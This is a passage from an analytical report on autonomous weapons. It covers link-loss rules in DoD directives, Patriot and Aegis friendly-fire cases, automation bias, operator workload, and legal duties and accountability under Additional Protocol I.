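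The Department of Defense's 2023 version leaves that sentence out. Presenting the new text to reporters, Horowitz called it "not a major policy change" and said one aim was to clarify the language (Breaking Defense, 2023). His description is mostly right for a search that engineers add on purpose. Under the 2023 text, a programmed search after link loss is an autonomous mode, so the drone still needs the senior review unless an exemption applies.

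The 2023 text also counts communications problems and jamming as possible causes of "failure", and requires designers to reduce the probability and consequences of failures to acceptable levels. A weapon must now finish an attack within the intended area as well as the intended time, or else stop or get further instructions. A drone without a link can't get instructions, so it must stop the attack if it is about to leave the intended area.

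But losing the link does not alone trigger that duty. If the drone can finish within its permitted area and time limit, it may continue under the directive. The 2012 sentence was also a rule about what the weapon could do, whereas the 2023 definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what people intend it to do. Suppose a target lock sometimes jumps to a second truck after the link fails, though nobody meant it to. Under the 2012 text, the design broke a rule. Under the 2023 text, the drone may still count as semi-autonomous, and testers have to notice the jump and judge whether the risk is acceptable.

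The exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles leaves another gap, because the directive has no specific rule on what such a weapon must do if it loses contact with its supervisor. The supervisor will often be far away and depend on a radio link. If jamming cuts that link, a gun on a robot vehicle may go on choosing targets when nobody can stop it. The gun still meets the definition of "operator-supervised", because its designers gave the operator a way to intervene.

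The update ordered in June 2026, still unpublished, could restore the old sentence or replace it with something better.

### A better missile, or a decision left to the jammer?

People who see link-loss settings as an improvement in guided weapons compare them with a fire-and-forget missile. The comparison is convincing for target lock, since a person has picked the target. A drone flying at 72 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 25 seconds, so the operator's judgement only has to hold for that long if the target stays still. An artillery crew can't call back a shell either. And a drone without target lock is still dangerous if its link fails in the final dive, since it may crash into whatever is in front of it.

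Target lock still puts bystanders at risk. An operator who planned to break off the attack if a bus came near can't do so once the link is lost, and the enemy can choose when that happens. The risk grows with distance, because a drone that stays locked on for several minutes may follow an army truck from an empty road into a crowded town. A force can limit the risk by allowing target lock only from short range and having the drone abandon the attack if it loses sight of the vehicle.

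A drone that searches for a target after losing its link isn't comparable to a missile, because no person has picked its target. An enemy who knows about the setting may get drones to search a market by placing a jammer nearby, or to attack their own troops by turning the jammer on as the troops' vehicles pass. A hill or the force's own jammers could also cut the link and start a search in the wrong place.

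Supporters can reply that without the search setting, a cheap jammer protects every truck on the road. That is a serious military disadvantage, but there are ways to reduce it that keep a person in control of the attack. Russia has used drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, whose signal radio jammers can't block, and groups of drones that relay one another's signals. However, a cable can snag or break, and relays need extra drones in the air.

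Some forces will prefer to fly certain missions without a control link from the start, because a drone without one has no link to jam and does not give away an operator's position. They should approve each of these flights as an autonomous attack, with limits on area, time and target that do not depend on anyone being able to intervene.

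## Can a crew supervise a weapon after switching it to automatic fire?

A crew can supervise a weapon on automatic fire if it has time to check the targets, knows what else is nearby and can stop a shot before it does harm. Air-defence crews have worked this way since the 1980s, but any of these conditions can fail. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft over Kuwait and Iraq with soldiers at the controls.

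### Aegis, Phalanx and Patriot

All three of these weapons can select and attack targets by themselves under conditions that people define beforehand, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026). A weapons control status defines what a crew may attack, while the mode determines what happens if the crew does nothing.

Aegis is the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers. Its radar can track more than 100 targets at once, and the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as an automated weapon "from detection to kill". Operators control it with stored rules called doctrine statements. According to a training text from Integrated Publishing, operators set the conditions and the computer acts automatically on any target that meets them. Under a hypothetical statement, the ship might fire at anything that flies towards it below 100 metres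 and faster than 900 kilometres an hour without identifying itself as friendly. Adding a condition, such as a maximum distance, can reduce the number of targets the ship fires at automatically.

The ship's captain can also have Aegis wait for an operator's permission before each engagement. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper by a US Navy commander, describes this as standard practice on peacetime missions. The crew can block firing more firmly by turning the key of a "Fire Inhibit Switch", which disables the missile launchers.

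The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends a ship in the last seconds before a missile would hit. In automatic mode it finds, tracks and shoots at targets within preset limits, while in manual mode a sailor must fire it. A sailor can stop the automatic mode but has little time to judge a target, because a missile at the speed of sound covers the last two kilometres in about six seconds. The main human decision is therefore whether to turn the mode on.

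Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, has two modes. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on air defence for decades, describes them in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. In both modes, the operator can abort a missile in flight. Automatic mode is mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which the crew can influence the computer's choices.

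Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where far more aircraft fly, and early studies found its software too "brittle" for ordinary air threats, meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous cases badly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews used it anyway against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, because a ballistic missile arrives too fast for an operator to work through every step. After that war, Hawley writes, the Army came to trust the mode more than it deserved.

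### The British Tornado, March 23, 2003

A Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado at 2:48 in the morning as the aircraft descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The battery sent a radio signal to check whether the aircraft was friendly but received no reply. The Patriot crew then launched a missile in self-defence, as its rules of engagement allowed, and the summary mentions no order from a headquarters.

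The ministry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was isolated from other units. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The summary doesn't state the firing mode. The crew had about a minute to decide and then launched a missile, which suggests semi-automatic mode. But Hawley's account suggests automatic mode, since he writes that a change of procedure after the loss let batteries "remain" in it.

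The time available to the crew is uncertain. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) puts the decision time at under ten seconds, while The Cove's *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities* gives three minutes from the Tornado's classification to its destruction. The figures may cover different parts of the same sequence.

American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the US inquiry blamed a failure of the Tornado's identification equipment and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. Nobody faced charges or discipline.

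The British board also found a fault in that equipment, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. But it listed seven other contributory factors. The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because it covered types from worldwide, rather than only those Iraq was likely to have. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for one of the identification signals that coalition aircraft used. The crew had trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

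### The F-16 that fired on a battery, March 24

In the second incident, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, Iraq, and the pilot fired a radar-homing missile at it. No Patriot was fired. The missile damaged the radar but caused no reported American casualties, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Air Force insisted that the pilot did not know the radar was American, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, which cites a history of the air war by Benjamin Lambeth.

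According to an early, unofficial account by StrategyPage (2003), the soldiers had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. The software then apparently identified the F-16 as friendly and did not fire. If so, that was the correct outcome, and it was reached without anyone at the battery supervising the system or giving an order about the F-16. An expert quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* expected the Pentagon to examine the automated mode, in which the radar can lock on to a target without an operator's intervention. To a pilot, that lock looks like the start of an attack, so it was dangerous even though no missile was launched.

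### The American F/A-18, April 2

Ten days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot battery killed Lieutenant Nathan White as he flew an F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. A clear account exists of both the battery's mode and the order.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told batteries to put their launchers on standby. The batteries could then stay in automatic mode without firing, and commanders could check again before anyone made a launcher ready. On April 2, a missile track appeared on the system. The tactical director, the officer running the engagement at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The battery was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.

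Hawley believes that the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know the battery's mode or forgot it in the rush. US Central Command's summary, however, reads as if the command centre meant to fire. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a copy of a news report from 2004, quotes the summary as finding that the centre "had to quickly launch a countermissile" and therefore ordered the battery to launch status. Central Command also found that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but its summary does not specify how.

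The accounts also differ on what the system detected. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Hawley traces the alarm to electromagnetic interference between radars, which produced a false missile track. The interceptor's own seeker, searching for a ballistic missile, found White's aircraft instead.

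### What changed afterwards

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required an Air Force controller to authorise each engagement. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar restrictions still applied. Commanders also barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic mode, according to Trench Art. These orders protected aircraft but weakened missile defence, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a controller can answer. No more missiles came, so the effect of the delay was never tested.

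Later changes were slower. The Army added checks to the chain of command, put cases like those of 2003 into its training and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. It did not make the training much longer, and crews still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended in 2004 that Patriot move towards a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy and that crews train on confusing and surprising scenarios.

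The Army also tried moving the decision to fire from the two people in a battery's control van to a new battalion coordination centre, where staff could build a fuller picture. Crews trained through the summer of 2006, and the Army then tested this arrangement with new software. Hawley, whose team observed the preparations and the test, found that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". Crews had completed their training events without reaching the required standard.

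The head of the British air force's Strike Command called for every aircraft to check its identification signal with a controller after take-off, and for a cockpit warning that covers every type of failure. With these measures, the Tornado's crew would have known that nobody could identify their aircraft.

### Why a watching crew misses the mistake

The F/A-18 case, as Hawley tells it, is an example of mode confusion, in which a person gives a command that is harmless in one mode but has a different effect in the machine's current mode. If Patriot had been in semi-automatic mode, "ready" would have left the decision to fire for later. A drone operator could make the same mistake by pressing "resume" to send the drone back to circling, when it will go back to attacking. A display that always shows the mode helps. So does a spoken order that includes the intended effect ("make ready, do not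 fire") and that the receiving crew has to repeat along with the weapon's current mode.

Automation bias is excessive reliance on a machine's output. It can make operators stop monitoring properly, or follow a recommendation without looking for evidence against it. Hawley found it in the Patriot crews of 2003 but put much of the blame on people outside the crews. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but this information never reached the training courses. The Army's board criticised "rote drills" that rewarded crews for following a routine.

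MIT Technology Review quotes the Defense Science Board as finding that the protocol was "largely automatic", which would have suited heavy missile attacks. The sky over Iraq was nothing like that. In the first 30 days there were nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriots might have been expected to counter, and 41,000 aircraft sorties, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war. Nine hit missiles and two hit friendly aircraft, a mistaken share of 18%. Yet two mistakes in 41,000 flights is only about one in 20,000. As on the captain's road, where civilian vehicles vastly outnumbered army trucks, a tiny error rate per object produced a high error rate per shot. (The rate was higher for aircraft that actually came within range of a Patriot, since many of the 41,000 never did.)

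Loss of alertness makes both problems worse. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are poor at watching a screen for hours while nothing happens, and someone who hasn't been following the air picture needs time to rebuild it. A crew that goes a long time without seeing an error also comes to believe that checking is pointless.

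*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tests cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who have yet to command a crew, for automation bias and for algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency to reject advice because a machine gave it. The results may not carry over to a tired crew that thinks a missile is coming.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. It finds that organisations can use the same technology differently, and that their doctrine, training and certification can introduce automation bias. It also warns that mishaps can still happen even when an organisation works to prevent the bias.

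In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The captain decided to fire, relying on the same bad data that an automatic mode would have used. Friend-or-foe equipment and a data link had been failing for weeks, and the ship's team had marked both jets "unknown". The Navy's investigators, quoted in Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), blamed "expectation and false belief" that the equipment was working.

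*Machine Failing* (2024) instead traces military accidents to how armed forces buy and develop software. In an earlier Patriot failure, the computer lost precision after running for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the problem and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long. Being more alert would not have helped the operators. Work thinks the loss of Iran Air Flight 655, which the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard, even supports more automation. He blames overloaded commanders and thinks better software for combining the data might have prevented the shootdown.

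These explanations are compatible. Better software would have reduced the false alarms in 2003, and a better-prepared crew would have caught more of those that remained. A commander in the field can't rewrite the software, but can decide how many weapons one person has to watch.

### Too many targets for one supervisor

Suppose one operator supervises ten drones over the captain's road and the roads around it. Each drone proposes a target every two minutes, and the operator needs 15 seconds to look at the picture, check the map for friendly patrols and decide.

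The operator needs 150 seconds to check ten proposals, but ten new ones arrive every 120 seconds. The operator can check only eight in that time, so the backlog grows by two every two minutes. After ten minutes, ten proposals are unchecked, and a new one waits two and a half minutes before the operator starts on it. After 20 minutes, the wait is five minutes, and most of the trucks have gone.

When the operator can't keep up, drones that need permission to attack lose targets, and drones that attack unless the operator objects make at least two in ten attacks without a check. The operator can keep up by cutting each check to 12 seconds, perhaps by no longer looking at the map, but an observer would still see a person approving or rejecting every target.

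Reducing the number of drones to eight brings the checks down to exactly 120 seconds in every 120. That is still too much, because proposals don't arrive evenly and the operator has no spare time to answer a radio call or look at a difficult case twice. With five drones, the checks take 75 seconds in every 120. Two operators can supervise ten drones with the same workload each, as long as they agree on who watches which.

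An operator who has enough time overall to check targets can still be too late to stop a particular attack. If a drone dives five seconds after selecting a truck, the operator cannot finish a 15-second check before it dives. The authorising commander therefore needs to know, before switching to automatic fire, how often the weapons will propose targets and how long they will wait before attacking.

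### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to measure how much a person contributes to what a weapon does. They use entropy, written *H*, which measures uncertainty in bits. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0, and an even chance between two outcomes has an entropy of 1. Their general formula is:

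Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*₁ … *Y*ₘ, *Y*ₐ, *Y*ₛ) / *H*(*Z*)

*Z* is the action that the whole system takes. The *Y* terms are the machine's sensor readings, its analysis of them and the action it selects. The top line is the uncertainty about *Z* that remains for someone who knows all of these, and the bottom line is the total uncertainty about *Z*. For a weapon that labels each object as a target or not and leaves the final choice to an operator, the formula shortens to:

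Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

Here *Y* is the machine's label and *Z* is whether the weapon attacks. The result is 0 if the label always predicts *Z*, and 1 if it does not help predict *Z*.

Suppose the machine examines 100 objects and labels 50 of them hostile. An operator who follows every label has a share of 0, despite having pressed the button 50 times. Another operator overrules one label in 50, attacking 49 of the "hostile" objects and one of the others. The weapon attacks 50 of the 100 objects, so *H*(*Z*) is 1. Given the label, the chance that the operator departs from it is 2%, so the remaining uncertainty is:

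−0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.14

This operator's share is about 14%. Overruling five labels in 50 would raise it to about 47%.

Douer and Meyer find that the human share is often low even when people have major functions in the system. They conclude that policies of keeping a human in the loop can mislead, because they describe a person's job rather than that person's effect. In their model, the measure is the same whether the operator has to authorise an attack or only has to refrain from stopping it.

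A high score doesn't mean good supervision, though. An operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 1. A careful operator who checked 100 labels and found every one correct would score 0, the same as one who approved them all without looking. The measure is also an average over many decisions, so it can't be used to divide the blame for one attack. The model assumes steady conditions and leaves out time pressure. The measure would be most useful in a trial that deliberately included false labels, where a score near 0 would mean the operator was letting the machine's mistakes through.

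### Taking control back

A crew may have several commands for stopping an automatic weapon, and has to know in advance what each one does. Changing Patriot from automatic to semi-automatic prevents new launches without permission, and putting the launchers on standby prevents all launches. Neither stops a missile already in the air, which needs a separate abort command.

A crew may have only seconds to stop a missile after launch. The Army's board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case for not aborting the missile after launch. But White's father, citing Navy officials' account of White's last radio call, said the missiles hit less than ten seconds after White saw them launch. In that time the director would have had to realise that the order had fired a missile, doubt the track and send the abort. Hawley called the board's view hindsight and thought the reprimand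 unwarranted.

For one of the ten drones, suppose the operator takes three seconds to notice a proposal, 15 to check it and one to press stop, and the signal takes another second to arrive. The stop command then reaches the drone 20 seconds after the proposal. If the drone hits its target after 12 seconds, the command is eight seconds too late. An operator who presses stop first and checks afterwards needs only five seconds. That is a sensible rule when missing a truck matters little, and designers can support it by having the drone circle once before it dives.

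According to Work, Aegis and Patriot can revert quickly to human control, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby. But operators don't regain an understanding of the situation just by switching modes. Research reviewed by Hawley shows that operators who have been out of the loop are slower to notice problems and to act. They need to know what the weapon has attacked, what it is about to attack and why, and a display can show some of this. Crews also need to practise taking over when the automation has failed, but Hawley warns that simulators rarely prepare them for the extreme cases.

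During the Gettysburg shootdown, someone in the air called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The cruiser had fired its two missiles within about a minute. According to the investigation, the battle watch captain gave no order to break off or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that crew members ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. Better identification software should prevent some of these emergencies, but a crew still needs someone assigned to call a halt who has practised doing it.

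The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, by the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and the law student Carolyn Sharp, argues that states must provide for this return of human control even if autonomous weapons become better than people at most decisions, because some situations will involve more than the data can show. They give the example of a Soviet officer who declined to report a computer warning of an incoming nuclear strike. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable, but it turned out to be false.

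Jensen and Sharp expect operators to defer to machines more as the machines improve, because disagreeing with a system that is usually right feels like making a mistake. Armed forces therefore have to build in a way for people to intervene and encourage them to use it. Commanders also need a way to intervene because, in Jensen and Sharp's view, nobody can hold them responsible for a weapon they can't control or switch off. Jensen and Sharp would penalise a person whose unjustified intervention makes things worse, but not one whose decision was reasonable at the time.

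That last proposal could undermine the others. An operator who fears punishment for a wrong stop may do nothing and let the machine be blamed. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado in 2003 went unpunished because it had followed the rules. That was fair to the crew, but it gave the next one little reason to doubt the computer. A force that wants operators to intervene would have to protect them from punishment for mistaken stops at least as well as it does for mistaken shots.

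### When a human check costs lives

Supporters of automatic fire reply that insisting on a human check gets people killed in a saturation attack, when an enemy launches more missiles than a crew can handle one by one. Montgomery opens with a fictional example in which an American destroyer is sailing past a Chinese-held reef in the South China Sea, with Aegis set to require permission to fire. A salvo of supersonic missiles appears, the crew has less than five seconds to respond, and the ship is lost. Such a shortage of time is realistic. If six missiles arrive within a minute and each check takes 15 seconds, the crew needs 90 seconds but has 60.

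Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts this argument. He considers near-autonomous operation necessary against large numbers of ballistic missiles, and warns that crews can trust a system too little as well as too much. He objects to using a mode designed for that emergency in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

A commander could therefore leave the weapon in semi-automatic mode until an attack exceeds what the crew can check, and switch it back when the attack ends. But the first salvo may arrive before anyone changes the mode. A commander who expects such an attack has a good reason to switch early, and can reduce the danger by keeping the ship's own aircraft out of the area where automatic fire is allowed.

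Limiting automatic fire to one kind of target gives less protection than it seems to, because the computer can report such a target where none exists. The battery that killed White in his F/A-18 was in automatic mode only for ballistic missiles, but its computer had produced a false missile track. A crew relying on such a limit needs independent evidence that the missile is real, such as detection by a second radar.

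The argument for automatic fire is usually weaker on land. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on his experience leading an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, where he authorised fire that wounded two of his own men. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close combat among civilians. The Patriot incidents suggest that even air defence is simple only when few friendly aircraft are present. A 15-second check on the captain's road may let a truck escape and carry shells to guns that later kill soldiers, but the crew usually has time to look for another truck.

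## What does international law require of the person who orders the switch?

A captain who switches a drone to autonomous mode has the same legal duties as one who approves every shot. The law of armed conflict binds people and states, not machines, so the duties stay with the captain while the drone searches for targets by itself. Lawyers disagree about whether the captain can fulfil all these duties before activating the mode or must fulfil some of them each time the weapon finds a target.

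### Duties in an attack

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, which also contains the duty to review new weapons. The rule of distinction allows forces to direct attacks only at enemy fighters and military objectives. The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks when the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

Article 57 adds practical precautions. People who "plan or decide upon an attack" must:

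- do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives
- choose weapons and methods that avoid harm to civilians, or at least minimise it
- refrain from launching an attack that they expect to be disproportionate

Forces must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Article 57 does not limit this duty to planners, so it also applies to an operator who sees a bus pull up beside the truck.

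Schmitt and Thurnher consider most of the protocol's rules on attacks to be customary law, so those rules bind American captains as well. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, and a platoon under fire can check less than a headquarters planning the next day's attack.

The duty to choose methods carefully applies to the switch. If the link works and an operator has time to look at each truck, remote operation will often stop the same trucks at less risk to civilians, so the captain needs a reason to switch to autonomous mode. Jamming can be a reason, as can good evidence that the software makes fewer mistakes than a tired operator, but saving the operator some work is a poor reason.

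Some kinds of target are harder to verify than others. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives "by nature", and they remain so. Other objects are military objectives only because of their present use. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to purely civilian use. A target profile based on the bus's military use would be wrong once that use ended.

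Autonomous weapons are even harder to use lawfully against people, because a soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target, and a soldier's status can change within seconds. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. The Ukrainian test near Bakhmut carried this risk.

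### Is the switch itself the attack?

Under remote operation, the captain can verify a particular truck before anyone fires at it, but when the weapon is switched to autonomous mode, there may not yet be a truck to verify.

According to Sari, the ICRC suggests that the operator must complete the verification before launching the weapon, which treats activation as the legally decisive moment. If a captain can't be sure at that moment that the drone will hit only military objectives, the captain should not activate it, or should narrow the search until they can be sure.

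Sari argues that nobody can complete the verification so early, because the duty concerns the specific person or object that the weapon will hit. He divides verification into four parts: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether the target is military in law, and identifying the individual target. The captain can do much of this at 13:45, including judging whether the traffic reports are reliable and deciding that army trucks as a class are military objectives. But no one can identify the individual truck until it drives onto the road, so Sari concludes that the duty continues after activation.

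Proportionality also depends on verifying the target first, because the rule applies only to attacks on military objectives. If the captain has not finished verifying the target, they have not finished weighing civilian harm against military advantage either.

The protocol's wording gives some support to each side. It defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which describes a missile strike better than pressing a button that may not lead to one. But Article 57 addresses people who "decide upon" an attack, and in autonomous mode the captain's decision to activate may be the only one a person makes. In 2021, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, whom Sari cites, treated how long an assessment made before activation remains valid as an open question.

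Sari's reading implies that the machine must do any verification that happens after the switch when no person is watching. The ICRC, however, holds that people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine. Sari thinks whether delegation is acceptable depends on how the operator and weapon divide the task. Matching a shape to a stored profile, for example, is a more limited job than deciding whether a civilian lorry has become a military objective.

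### Eight hours above the road

Suppose the captain instead uses a launcher with a camera and four small missiles, hidden on a hillside above the road. At 06:00 the captain puts it in autonomous mode for eight hours, with army trucks as the target. Aerial pictures show an empty road, and nobody has reason to expect civilians. At 07:00 the launcher strikes a passing truck full of ammunition and harms no civilians. At 08:30 about 200 people fleeing a shelled village stop to rest beside the road, and they stay all day. More trucks full of ammunition pass at 10:00 and 12:00. If one explodes beside the families, ten people are likely to die.

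If the switch counts as the attack, a single attack begins at 06:00. The captain must verify the class of target and estimate the harm to civilians for all eight hours together. Lawyers would judge that estimate on the information reasonably available at 06:00, so it may be lawful even if it proves badly wrong. After 08:30 the captain's main obligation is to cancel the attack if the danger becomes apparent. An observer's radio report at 08:40 would make it apparent. If no one is watching the road, the danger may never become apparent, and the missiles fired at 10:00 and 12:00 could kill 20 people without the captain having broken this rule.

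A captain can't escape responsibility by not looking, because Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations. Eight hours without a check is hard to reconcile with that duty.

If each engagement is a separate attack, there are three attacks, and someone has to verify the target and weigh the harm before each one. The captain's information dates from 06:00 and is still correct at 07:00, but it is wrong by 10:00. The captain therefore needs either fresh information about the road and a way to stop the launcher, or a permission that expires before the information is out of date.

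How the strikes are counted also affects the assessment of proportionality. Suppose the captain had known at 06:00 that the families were coming. If the strikes count as one attack, 20 expected deaths are weighed against three trucks, or about seven deaths per truck. If they count as separate attacks, the 07:00 strike is expected to kill no civilians, while each of the others is expected to kill ten and has to be justified by the value of one truck. Britain and several other states declared when they joined the protocol that they would assess military advantage from an attack "considered as a whole". A commander who counted eight hours of strikes as one attack could use that declaration to justify two strikes that would be disproportionate on their own by combining them with one that was not, and a longer activation would allow more such strikes to be included.

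Defenders of the single-attack view can object that requiring separate verification would outlaw almost every weapon that flies beyond its operator's control. The law requires only "feasible" verification, which partly answers this objection. But the captain made later checks impossible by choosing eight hours without supervision, and the duty to choose methods carefully applies to that choice.

Both views lead to similar advice. The captain could approve the launcher for one hour at a time and have an observer check the road before each renewal. The observer would see the families at 09:00 and the captain would not renew the approval, so the trucks at 10:00 and 12:00 would get through with their ammunition. Hourly renewal reduces the danger but does not remove it, because the launcher would still have fired if a truck had come between 08:30 and 09:00.

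### Who can be liable?

If a missile kills people beside the road, several individuals and the state may be held responsible. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, covers the individuals. The United States and Russia have not joined it, but the court can try their soldiers for crimes committed on the territory of a member such as Ukraine.

| Who | For what | What a prosecutor or claimant has to show |
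|---|---|---|
| The authorising commander | The order to switch | The commander meant to attack civilians, or knew that the harm to them would be clearly excessive |
| A commander | Crimes by subordinates (Article 28) | Troops under the commander's effective control committed a crime, the commander knew or should have known, and the commander failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, stop or report it |
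| The operator | His or her own acts, such as widening the search area to include a market | The same intent or knowledge as for the commander. An order is no excuse if it was manifestly unlawful |
| The state | Any breach by its armed forces | A breach occurred. Nobody needs to have had a guilty mind |

Article 28 applies as usual when a human subordinate misuses an autonomous mode. If a lieutenant keeps setting the launcher to attack ambulances, and the captain reads the reports and does nothing, the captain can be guilty of the lieutenant's crimes.

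Command responsibility under Article 28 of the Rome Statute works badly when the "subordinate" is the launcher. It requires that somebody else committed a crime, and a machine cannot commit one because it has no intent. The duties Article 28 imposes do not make sense either, because a captain can switch off or repair a launcher but cannot punish it or report it to a prosecutor.

The difference in mental standards is more serious. Commanders can be liable for their subordinates' crimes if they "should have known" about them, but the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge when the crime arises from the commander's own order. A captain who carelessly sends an autonomous weapon among refugees therefore usually isn't guilty of a war crime, although the same captain could be guilty for carelessly failing to notice that a sergeant was planning a massacre. Legislators could extend command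 responsibility to machines, but a criminal court should not do so by analogy, because defendants are entitled to know the law in advance.

An older rule, better suited to machines, requires military vessels and aircraft to be under the command of an appropriate person. In *Command and the Future of Autonomous Military Platforms*, Liivoja and Massingham examined whether this rule restricts autonomy. The treaties' wording, context and purpose gave no conclusive answer, so they turned to the drafting history and later state practice. They conclude that a commander need not directly oversee every decision, and that the test is whether the system is fulfilling the commander's intent.

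By that test, a drone that destroys an ammunition truck is under the captain's command even if the captain never saw the truck. The cooperative's flour truck is a harder case, because a drone that hits it has followed its target profile perfectly but has not done what the captain wanted. The rule can't determine guilt, however, because it concerns how forces organise themselves and creates no crime.

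### Is there an accountability gap?

Critics of autonomous weapons say that people may die unlawfully without anyone being answerable. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, lists "erosion of accountability" among the dangers. According to ThePrint, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the UN talks on these weapons, told reporters in March that some states want new rules to close "supposed accountability gaps", since present law places obligations on states and individuals but not on machines.

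Schmitt and Thurnher reply that even a fully autonomous weapon depends on human decisions. Somebody has to program it to work within certain limits, and somebody has to decide to use it in a particular place. Fault can lie in either decision. The US government takes a similar position, which the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* traces to principles that the United States helped draft in 2019, under which people can't delegate responsibility to machines. Robert Work relies on the same idea when he advises American commanders that activating an autonomous weapon is itself a decision to use force.

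This reply is convincing when the captain knows about the families and activates the launcher anyway. A prosecutor can base the case on that decision, and it makes little difference that software fired the missile.

The reply is weaker if the captain never asked about refugees, even though the brigade's log had recorded the shelling of the village the evening before. In that case the captain has probably broken Article 57, so the state is responsible and may owe compensation. A court-martial might convict the captain of neglecting a duty. But the captain has probably not committed a war crime under the Rome Statute, which requires intent, not just carelessness.

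Suppose everyone was careful, but the weapon killed someone because its software mistook a farmer's grain lorry for an army truck, for a reason no test had revealed. Nobody is guilty of a crime, and the state may not have broken the law either, since the law requires only feasible precautions. The victim's family has no certain claim against anyone.

Much of this gap already exists when people control the weapons. An operator who carelessly mistakes a grain lorry for an army truck on a video screen would not normally face prosecution at the International Criminal Court. Nobody faced charges after a Patriot shot down a British Tornado in 2003, although soldiers were at the Patriot's controls.

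Autonomous modes make such cases more common. When a weapon is operated remotely, a court can ask why a person chose to attack a particular vehicle, but after the switch it can often ask only why a person accepted a particular risk. International criminal law is much better suited to judging the choice of a target than the acceptance of a risk.

Scale adds a further difficulty. Suppose that each autonomous attack has a 2% chance of hitting civilians by mistake and that the attacks are independent. A captain who orders one can honestly expect it to go well. For a brigade commander whose units carry out 200 of them, the chance of at least one such mistake is:

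1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

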